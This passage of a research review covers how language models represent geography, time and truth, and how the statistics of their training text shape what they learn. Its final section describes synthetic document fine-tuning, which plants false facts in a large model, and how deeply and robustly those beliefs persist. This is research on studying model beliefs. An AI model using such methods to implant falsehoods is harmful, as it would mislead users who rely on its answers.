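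Louwerse and Zwaan also had 28 students in Memphis mark the same cities on a blank sheet. The table shows the correlation between each newspaper's map and both the true map and the students' average map, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Newspaper | Longitude, true map | Longitude, students' map | Latitude, true map | Latitude, students' map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
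| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The newspaper maps are rough. The students' map correlated with the true map at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, but in five of the six comparisons a newspaper map resembled the students' map more than the true one. With only 50 cities, differences of this size could be due to chance.

The results for population are clearer. The students' guesses correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with how often the newspapers mentioned a city, but at only 0.51 with its actual population. They guessed 1.5 million for Las Vegas and 0.8 million for San Antonio, while the study's official figures were 258,000 and 936,000. Las Vegas was mentioned 209 times in the *New York Times* sample and San Antonio 127 times. A model that estimated population from mentions would therefore make some of the students' mistakes.

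The *New York Times* map was also more accurate for cities mentioned more often. Its overall correlation with true positions was 0.24 for the 33 least-mentioned cities and 0.59 for the seven most-mentioned.

Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, looked for human distortions in newer word vectors, which an algorithm learns by predicting which words occur together. They estimated a city's latitude from how much closer its vector lies to "North" than to "South":

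text latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. Across 25 European capitals and eight languages, real latitude accounted for about 24% of the variation in text latitude, and the figure for longitude was 10%.

The researchers then asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities lies further north. The real difference in latitude better predicted whether students answered correctly, but the difference in text latitude better predicted how quickly they gave correct answers. A second experiment with a map showed the same pattern. The vectors thus seem to capture something about how people think of places beyond their actual locations. The effect is small, since text latitude accounted for about 7% of the variation in response times and real latitude for about 5%.

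### Coordinates and dates inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps inside Meta's Llama-2 models. They fed a model the names of places, such as "Caspian Sea", and recorded its activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, and tested it on names it had not seen. Other probes predicted dates. The measure of fit is

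R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A probe that guesses the average location for every place scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| What the probe predicts | Number of names | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
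| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark left out places whose Wikipedia articles had few readers, so the worldwide score applies to fairly well-known places. They also found single neurons that respond to location or date. Setting one of these neurons to different values changed the 7B model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. This is some evidence that the model uses this information.

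A probe could score well even if the model records only which country a place is in, because the probe can learn from its training labels where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Leaving the country out raised this share from 7% to 16% for the 70B model, while random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the hidden countries in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model contains a real map.

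Two studies from 2026 reduce how much the original scores can show. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well a simple program can place cities from spelling alone, since place names contain clues to their language and region. Counts of two- to four-letter sequences reached an R² of 0.61 worldwide. The 70B model therefore covers

(0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77

of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so spelling does not explain the result for the world. For New York City, however, spelling alone reaches 0.33. Llama-2's scores of 0.22 to 0.36 may reflect little more than borough names and street numbers.

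*World Properties without World Models* (2026) compared language models with static word vectors, which stay the same whatever the context. The static vectors reproduced much of the result for places and dates. Language models often did better, mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and much less at ordering them within a country or century. This suggests that the suspicion that the probes had mainly found country membership was at least partly right.

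### How a map gets into word statistics

That simple word vectors contain much of the map does not make it any less about the world. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how the world's layout gets into word counts. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the time between them:

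P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d)

P(i) is how often month *i* appears, P(i, j) is how often the two months appear together, and C is a function of the gap *d*. Karkada and colleagues prove that vectors learned from such counts form a closed loop. Its largest component is a circle:

w(i) = *a* · (cos(2π*i*/12), sin(2π*i*/12))

The predicted vectors for the months lie on a circle, where January and February have a cosine similarity of cos 30° ≈ 0.87 and January and July have a similarity of −1. Years do not wrap around, so their predicted vectors form an open curve. Those for places form a sheet from which a linear probe can read coordinates. Both the internal activations of language models and word vectors trained on Wikipedia matched these predictions.

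The researchers then deleted all the counts of months appearing together, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The use of many other words also depends on the season. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August", and a few such words were enough to restore the order. Text can therefore determine a structure that no sentence states, even without the most direct evidence for it.

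On this account, a short distance between two vectors means that writers use the two words in similar contexts. A map recovered from the vectors is accurate as long as writers use the names of nearby places in similar contexts. If they associate Reno more with the deserts to its east than with the California cities to its west, Reno should appear too far east on the map.

Larger models are also trained on atlases, encyclopaedias and lists of coordinates, so much of Llama-2's map may come from sentences that state locations outright. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, a 2025 paper, tested whether a model can assemble a map from local information. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on local descriptions, then used its activations for two places to predict the distance between them. A nonlinear probe was off by 0.85 km on average and a linear one by 17.9 km.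 The linear probe's failure is hard to interpret, because distance is not a linear function of coordinates and such a probe could fail even if the activations contained a perfect map. The nonlinear probe may have done part of the calculation itself, but it could hardly have been so accurate unless the activations contained the layout.

### Reno and San Diego

Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, described a case where people's mental map differs from the true one. They asked people in San Diego, California, to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada, from memory. Most put Reno to the northeast, but it is to the northwest, at about 119.8° west compared with San Diego's 117.1°. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people remember how states lie relative to each other and work out the positions of cities from that. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people assume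 that Reno is east of San Diego.

In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) asked three models this question and 13 others, ten times each. In seven of the questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer.

| Correct answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to Reno | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
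| All seven misleading questions | 16% | 33% | 7% |
| The seven other questions | 86% | 86% | 89% |

The models' most common wrong answer about Reno was "northeast", which is also the most common wrong answer people give. The misleading questions were also harder because their cities tend to lie closer to due north, south, east or west of each other, deviating by about 12 degrees on average, compared with 19 for the other questions. This does not explain everything, because New York is only 2 degrees north of due west from Lisbon, and all three models got that question right every time, as expected if they follow the popular picture of the map, which is correct for those two cities.

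These answers can differ from the information the models encode. When Fulman and colleagues asked about Portland and Toronto, GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates but the wrong direction. Llama-2 shows a similar mismatch across studies. Probes recover US locations from the 70B model with an R² of 0.86, yet a Llama-2 model of that size got the Reno question wrong all ten times. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may have been trained on text about the Reno example, so a correct answer from them would be weak evidence.

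A more direct test would read the two longitudes from the activations, but one pair of cities is not enough. If longitudes in the data have a standard deviation of 15 degrees, an R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of √0.14 × 15, or about 5.6 degrees, which is twice the gap between Reno and San Diego. Training the probe can also hide the model's errors. If the model places all of Nevada too far east, a probe trained on the true coordinates of other Nevada towns can learn to shift the state back. Researchers would need to leave Nevada out of the probe's training data, then check many such pairs for errors in the same direction as people's mistakes.

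Even a perfect result would show only that the model's map doesn't copy the average person's. The model could still have taken the right positions from atlases. Surveyors settled Reno's location long ago, so expert consensus about it matches the truth.

Models may also distort time as people do. *The Other Mind* (2025) asked models how similar pairs of years are. Larger models tended to rate years as more alike the further they were from about 2025, much as people find it harder to tell large quantities apart. For example, 1500 and 1520 would be more alike than 2000 and 2020. The models may have learned a human sense of time from text, or they may distinguish recent decades more easily because people have written far more about them.

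### Colour and the convergence of text and images

Accurate knowledge about colour is knowledge about people. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues that found that language models' representations of colour reflect the structure of colour perception. Karkada and colleagues note more recent evidence that models trained only on text arrange hues in a wheel, and suggest that word statistics may explain this too. Violet light has a wavelength of about 400 nanometres and red light about 700, so they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but they are neighbours on the wheel because of how human eyes and brains process light. A colour wheel inside a language model is therefore good evidence that text conveys human perception, but it doesn't show that the model can represent colour independently of human perception.

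*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models grow and improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when one model learns from text and another from images. Huh and colleagues argue that the best explanation is that the models are approaching the statistical structure of the reality that text and images both partly capture. If they are right, a text-trained model's representations are about more than what people write.

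Some later evidence supports the convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to output that word. A single rotation approximately matched one model's vectors to another's, including vectors for words not used to find the rotation. The researchers also took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The model then reported a different object in that region. The resemblance between the two models is therefore more than superficial, because a vector from one has the expected effect in the other.

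Others dispute how much convergence there is and what causes it. Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the apparent agreement may partly reflect chance correlations, which become easier to find as the number of possible correlations grows. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agree mostly in how they process their input, and that they agree most on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Comparison with untrained random models suggested that shared architecture accounts for part of the agreement.

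*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. When an internal state responds both to a thing and to something that regularly goes with it, we need to explain why the state represents one and not the other. A language model's internal state, for example, could represent Reno or what people write about Reno. Agreement between models does not settle this unless they get their information independently, and vision models are not fully independent of human concepts, because people choose what to photograph and which categories image classifiers learn. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that what vision and language models share also matches fine distinctions in human judgments. This result fits convergence on the world and convergence on human concepts equally well.

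Images can still correct text about things that cameras record, such as the shape of a coastline. But a photograph of someone cracking their knuckles contains no evidence about whether the habit causes arthritis. Convergence with vision models therefore gives little reason to trust a language model on the medical and scientific questions where popular belief is wrong.

### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

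A model can predict well and still lack the structure that produced its data. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map those directions implied contained impossible streets, and the models did worse when they had to handle detours.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits. They then gave it a small amount of new data and looked at how it extrapolated, to see which patterns it tended to follow. The model predicted orbits very accurately. But when the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets and fitted a formula to its predictions, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity, in which force falls with the square of distance.

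More data does not seem to fix the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that it occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data. The paper compares the model to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, rather than to Newton, who explained what causes them. It attributes what such models learn to their inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others.

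Other models recover the hidden state behind their data. Othello-GPT was trained on moves from the board game Othello, in which a move can flip an opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg found that a linear probe could identify with 99% accuracy whether a square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. A method based on who had placed each disc, ignoring the flips, reached 81%. Othello-GPT probably recovers the board because the legal moves depend directly on it, so the model needs it to predict the next move. A model trained on orbits, by contrast, can predict the next point from the shape of the path without representing any force.

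Only some of these models learned from human prose.

| Model | Training data | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Human prose | Rough maps with some human distortions |
| Llama-2 | Mostly human prose | Coordinates and dates, most reliably at the level of countries and centuries |
| Othello-GPT | Game moves | The state of the board |
| Taxi model | Sequences of turns | An incoherent street map |
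| Orbit model | Planetary trajectories | Accurate orbits, but not Newton's law |

The failures of the taxi and orbit models therefore cannot come from human misconceptions, because their training data contained none. Training rewarded accurate prediction, which the models could mostly achieve without a coherent map or a law of gravity. A language model has the same problem, and its training data also contains people's mistakes. It can state Newton's law because physicists wrote it down, but training does little to make it learn an unwritten law unless that law helps predict what people write.

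## Models trained from scratch on known mixtures of true and false text

Researchers rarely know how often a large model's training text asserts or denies the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, or which writers do each. They can avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves. They choose some facts, decide how often and in what way to misstate them, and train a small network from scratch on the result.

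Training a model from scratch on a known mixture of true and false text separates truth from frequency, which tend to go together in real text. If the experimenter makes a false answer more common than the true one, a model that tracks truth will answer differently from one that tracks majority opinion. If both answers are equally common, frequency can't explain why a model gives the true one more often. The experimenter also decides what is true, so nobody can dispute the labels.

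These experiments are less realistic because most of the networks are tiny by commercial standards, and their facts are pairs of arbitrary symbols or school mathematics. A real fact leaves traces in many kinds of text, such as the admission logs that contradict the full-moon story, but an invented pair of symbols appears only in the sentences that state it. "True" is then only a label the experimenter assigns, and it can affect the network only through some pattern in the text, such as how often an answer appears or what appears near it.

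### How a truth direction can form

Ravfogel and colleagues started from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

Each sequence in the artificial corpus has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. For example, a sequence could represent "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. In a true sequence both attributes are correct, and in a false sequence both are random. The share of true sequences is ρ.

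Suppose a network has memorised the facts and must predict the last token, which is one of *A* possible attributes. If it ignores whether the first pair was correct, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*A* and each of the others (1 − ρ)/*A*. A network that uses whether the first pair was correct can predict better. After a correct pair, it can give the correct attribute a probability close to 1, and after a wrong pair, it should spread its probability evenly over all the attributes.

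The saving has a simple form when *A* is large, because the last token then almost always reveals whether the sequence was true. Uncertainty about that token is the sum of two parts: uncertainty about whether the sequence is true, and the (1 − ρ) log₂ *A* bits that remain once this is known. Checking the first pair removes the uncertainty about whether the sequence is true, which is the binary entropy of ρ:

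H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, the hedging network needs 0.170 bits on average for the last token. The checking network needs 0.01 × 9 = 0.090 bits, so it saves 0.080 bits, close to the formula's 0.081.

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Saving on the last token, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

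Tracking one bit that records whether a sequence is true or false helps a model most when true and false sequences are equally common, but it still helps a little when false sequences are rare.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on such sequences with ρ = 0.99 and saw two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts, but it still predicted the correct final attribute with near certainty after a false first pair. A linear probe couldn't separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. Around the same time, the network became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair, so it had begun to use the distinction. The linear separation also appeared at ρ = 0.999, though later, but it didn't appear when every sequence was true.

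The researchers worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the network. The network retrieves the correct attribute for the subject and subtracts the attribute given in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector. A normalisation step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what is left after a match and makes the next prediction more confident. After a mismatch, more is left over and the prediction spreads probability more evenly. This partly answers the earlier doubt about whether training on prediction would lead a network to compare sentences with the facts. In this network, the comparison lowers the prediction error and produces the truth direction.

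But the network compares the sentence with the answer it has memorised, which is the most frequent one. Ravfogel and colleagues say that "truth" in their set-up means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. Suppose 99% of the sequences about knuckle cracking gave "arthritis" as its effect. The network would memorise "arthritis", and a doctor's denial would lower its confidence in whatever the doctor wrote next. The experiment shows that a truth direction can arise in a network whose only evidence of truth is frequency, as the corpus-majority version of the consensus hypothesis predicts.

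### Whether real text and real models fit the pattern

To check whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a dataset in which people labelled whether events mentioned in documents really happened. Of 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If mentions were false independently of each other, two mentions from the same document would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

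This is weaker support than it looks. The labels mark whether the document presents an event as having happened, so "the army did not attack" contains a false event even if the sentence is true. Denials may cluster for reasons unrelated to a writer's reliability. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but they come from *MAVEN* (2020), a collection of Wikipedia articles, which seem poorly suited to finding unreliable writers.

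Tests on larger models are more persuasive. In Llama 3 8B, the correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones. Pushing the activations towards "true" tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences. A model trained on ordinary text therefore does assign a higher probability to false statements when they follow other false statements.

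The two phases overlap more in a large model, though memorisation still comes first. Ravfogel and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved during its training. After 1,000 steps it could complete 0.6% of the test facts, and a truth probe had an AUC of 0.47, no better than chance. After 10,000 steps the figures were 55% and 0.67, and at the end of training they were 88% and 0.83. The researchers found no sign that normalisation created the direction in this model, so the mechanism in the small network is only one possible way for it to form.

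A model's progress can also reverse during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved versions of OLMo3, another open model. Their prompts contained correctly labeled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, followed by a surprising truth or a common misconception. One test item was the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that has learned from the examples to judge by plausibility will get such items wrong. Performance rose and fell repeatedly during training, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. A scientist who wants to use a model to assess a disputed claim would therefore benefit from checking several saved versions, because any one of them may come from a period of poor performance.

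### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

In the four-token corpus, the true answer was also the most common one. Krestnikov (2026) removed that advantage in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors are random. In another, they are coherent, meaning that one false rule produces all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

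| Solution to 3 × (2*x* + 5) − 4*x* | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2*x* + 15 | The distributive law, *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *ac* |
| Random error | 2*x* + 11 | A slip that differs from problem to problem |
| Coherent error | 2*x* + 5 | The false rule *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, applied every time |

Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this comparison favours the correct answer whenever the error can take several forms. Suppose a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text, where half the answers are correct and the other half are random errors spread evenly over ten forms. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer is therefore ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, even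 though the wrong answers together are just as probable as the correct one.

The remedy is to add up all the wrong answers that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

In the example this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, as it should. A value above 50% means the model favours the correct answer more than its frequency alone would explain. The table compares this summed share with pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the correct solution scores higher than the one wrong solution in the corpus.

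| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, summed share | Coherent errors, summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors in the training text were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct answers, and the figure was 59.4% on a separate corpus. The preference for correct answers is therefore real, but it is 9 points above neutral, about a quarter of the 37 points that pair accuracy suggests.

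Small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in training, and the sum counts all of it as wrong, so their low shares don't mean that they favour errors. In a related test with no false solutions, the smallest model still gave the correct answers 64% of the probability, while the largest gave them 99.7%.

With coherent errors, no model favoured the correct answer. The shares were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia text, Krestnikov applied one consistent set of substitutions to half the training paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models favoured the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of cases. Pair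 accuracy is a fair test in this experiment because each paragraph has only one false version.

Pair accuracy still helps predict which single answer a model will give. Random errors divide probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one even if the model has no preference for truth. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out their most likely solutions, those trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time and those trained with coherent errors 35.5%. This division of probability may explain most of what looks like a sense of truth in such a model.

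The frequency of errors matters far more when they are coherent than when they are random. In the smallest models, the false solution won 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the corpus, and 90% when it made up 80%. With four different random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still assigned 36% of the probability to the correct answer, which made up only 20% of the solutions.

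### Errors that the model can predict

A further experiment suggests that predictability makes an error harder for a model to reject. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on multiplication problems where each wrong answer is the correct product plus an offset. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem selects the offset from a table of ten. If the entry for 7 is +3, for example, the false answer to 12 × 7 is always 87. In the random version, the wrong answers follow no pattern. Krestnikov scored both versions against the same set of possible wrong answers.

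At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with the random offsets and 43.4% with the learnable ones, where 50% is neutral. The largest model's results were similar. When the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%.

The learnable pattern removed the truth's advantage, and there are two possible explanations for the drop below neutral. The models may have moved towards the false system, or they may have become less sure of the arithmetic and spread their probability more widely. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the false answer that the digit selects, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability, which supports the second explanation.

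The paper's title comes from an explanation that the experiments no longer support. A model that predicts text well can compress it into fewer bits. One correct rule takes less space than thousands of unrelated mistakes, so compression might favour truth. If so, false systems that take more space to describe should lose more probability. The first version of the paper seemed to confirm this, since pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two competing false rules. But when Krestnikov counted every possible wrong answer, the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another test, a false rule required a table of up to 64 constants, and the apparent effect again vanished under the full count.

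Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that filtering grows stronger as the false system takes more information to describe, that coherent errors push correct answers below neutral, and that the preference for correct answers exists at every model size. Compression remains the motivation for the experiments, but they did not measure it as a cause.

Coherent errors also don't always survive. When a false rule always added the same constant to the result of the first multiplication, a model with 86 million parameters favored the correct answer, giving it 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov has no full explanation, but notes that the rest of each solution was correct.

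Connecting a false rule to other facts may also weaken it. When Krestnikov tied the problems to checks from other areas of mathematics, pair accuracy under coherent errors rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 61% in the largest. We would expect this if a false rule causes prediction errors wherever it conflicts with something else in the text. But Krestnikov didn't measure the summed share in this case, so vote-splitting could explain part of the rise.

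Random errors in the answers scatter around the right answer, but random errors in the descriptions of the cases can still mislead a model. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had to learn a rule from inputs with some bits randomly flipped. They could learn a simpler rule instead of the true one. Medical records with correct diagnoses but mistyped symptoms might have a similar effect.

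### Learning who is reliable

Krestnikov's problems included no information about who wrote them. Real text often contains clues to its author, and a network could in principle use them to learn which writers are reliable and reject a popular falsehood.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi and colleagues tested part of this idea with invented arithmetic. Each equation begins with a token naming the agent who wrote it. Every operator has two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. In one corpus, agents A and B nearly always use the true interpretation of every operator, and C and D nearly always use the false one. In the comparison corpus, each agent is truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent is reliable in general.

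The researchers then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the small network's next answer would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better when the corpus contained a consistently truthful group. If an agent had been truthful about three operators and resembled a truthful group, the network also gave the true answer for a fourth operator, for which it had no examples from that agent. Without such a group, the network predicted false answers on the fourth operator for the most truthful of these agents, because the known agent they most resembled was wrong about it.

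A further probing test of the writer hypothesis used the network's activations from just before it gave an answer. One linear probe read the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy, and another read the false answer with 79% to 96% accuracy. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were less than 50% accurate. These results held whether or not the agent was truthful. The network apparently computed both answers, even when it was about to write the false one, and then output the one that suited the agent.

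The network learned that there were two groups, with A and B on one side and C and D on the other, and what each group would say. But nothing in the corpus indicated which group's answer was true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave its structure unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for personas in Alpaca, a chatbot built on one of Meta's models. They trained it on answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and human judges rated its answers to unrelated questions. Training on true answers raised the truthful share from 32% to 58%, and training on false answers lowered it to 7%. This suggests a general switch between truthful and untruthful answers. But on a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA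 may therefore come from habits that suit that test, such as answering "no".

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested how a source's past reliability affects what a model later learns from it. In most of their experiments, they further trained an existing model, Pythia-2.8B. They replaced the names of famous people in the training text with random aliases and included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. Definitions with one tag always agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the text, such as one identifying xyz as a queen, while definitions with another tag always conflicted with such pairs.

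The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about a new alias more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in this second round of training rewarded the difference, so the tags' earlier record had changed how much the model learned from each source. The effect was small, and it also appeared weakly in a small network that the researchers trained from scratch on number puzzles. In one test, the model learned even more from definitions with an unfamiliar tag, and this result remains unexplained.

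This trust extends to the reliable source's errors. When the tags were right about 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more readily than true ones from the unreliable source. A model could absorb a rare mistake from a good textbook in the same way, and the mistake's origin might be hard to trace afterwards. With the usual word order, a linear probe on the model's activations couldn't identify which tag had introduced an alias, so the source seems to have influenced what the model stored without being recorded alongside it.

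In this experiment, a source counts as "reliable" if it agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could therefore gain support simply by being widespread and consistent. Real training text also lacks neat tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that developers usually train models on documents without source information, so the models have mainly style to go by. A model may then give a polished article that repeats a myth as much weight as a medical journal.

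### Which human errors prediction should filter out

The experiments suggest sorting human errors more by how they are distributed in text and how well a reader could predict them than by how wrong they are.

| Human error | Example | Likely result in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Misremembered dates and mistakes in arithmetic | The correct answer usually comes first |
| A bias that follows a pattern | Guessing that Reno lies east of San Diego because Nevada lies east of California | Little or no filtering, because the question itself predicts the mistake |
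| A myth within a recognisable group | Flat-Earth beliefs | The model keeps it as the group's opinion, next to the general answer |
| A myth that most writers repeat | The knuckle myth, if most text asserts it | The myth comes first, unless other text conflicts with it |
| An error that trusted sources share | A wrong measurement that one paper copies from another | The model keeps it, possibly more firmly than a popular myth |

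The last row matters most for science. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which examines errors in data collected from scientific papers, describes how a misread unit or a wrong value can spread through citations until it outnumbers the correct one. Statistics alone then cannot distinguish the two. The paper gives two ways to distinguish them. One is to trace where each value came from, which would show when forty papers rest on a single measurement. The other is to check values against physical laws, because a wrong value may violate a law that connects it to other quantities.

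A language model usually has little information about where a claim came from, so it is most likely to correct a field's shared mistake when the mistake conflicts with other text in its training data. If every handbook gives the wrong melting point for a compound, but hundreds of papers report experiments in which the compound was still solid above that temperature, the correct value would help the model predict those papers. Without such papers, training would favor the handbooks' value.

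## Models taught false facts after their main training

Unlike the networks trained from scratch, which learned only from the experimenter's corpus, a large trained model has already learned a great deal, some of which will conflict with almost any new falsehood. Researchers can train such a model further on thousands of documents that assert a false claim, then check whether its representation of the claim has moved along the truth direction.

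Movement alone would not refute the truth hypothesis, which allows a model to be misled, just as a careful reader who saw only forged newspapers would end up with false beliefs. The cause of the movement is more informative. If only the number of repetitions determines whether a claim moves, the direction follows text. If claims that clash with the model's other knowledge move less than other claims after the same number of repetitions, something besides repetition is involved.

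### Planting a fact with synthetic documents

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues described in 2025. The researcher starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world, and the target model trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction.

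Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, improved the procedure and tested how far its effects reach. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents (about 20 million tokens) mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents were based on elaborate descriptions of the claims. For example, the description for the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices in Fibonacci ratios includes an invented discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and brain scans that explain the effect.

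For comparison, they also tried the best of 20 persuasive system prompts and a "mechanistic" editing method that directly overwrites associations in the network's parameters.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its main training. They measure it in three ways.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. One planted claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

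The second is robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text based on the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

The third is internal representation, which they measured with probes.

Editing mostly failed even the tests of generality. Prompting passed many of them, but prompted models abandoned the false facts when challenged. Kansas voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, but one planted fact was that they had approved it by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the prompted model gave the real result, while the model trained on documents repeated the false one.

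Longer reasoning did little to correct the planted claims. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B reason at greater length, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Planted claims also persisted at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones.

The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the error, so it evidently still had access to the correct one.

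### What two kinds of probe found

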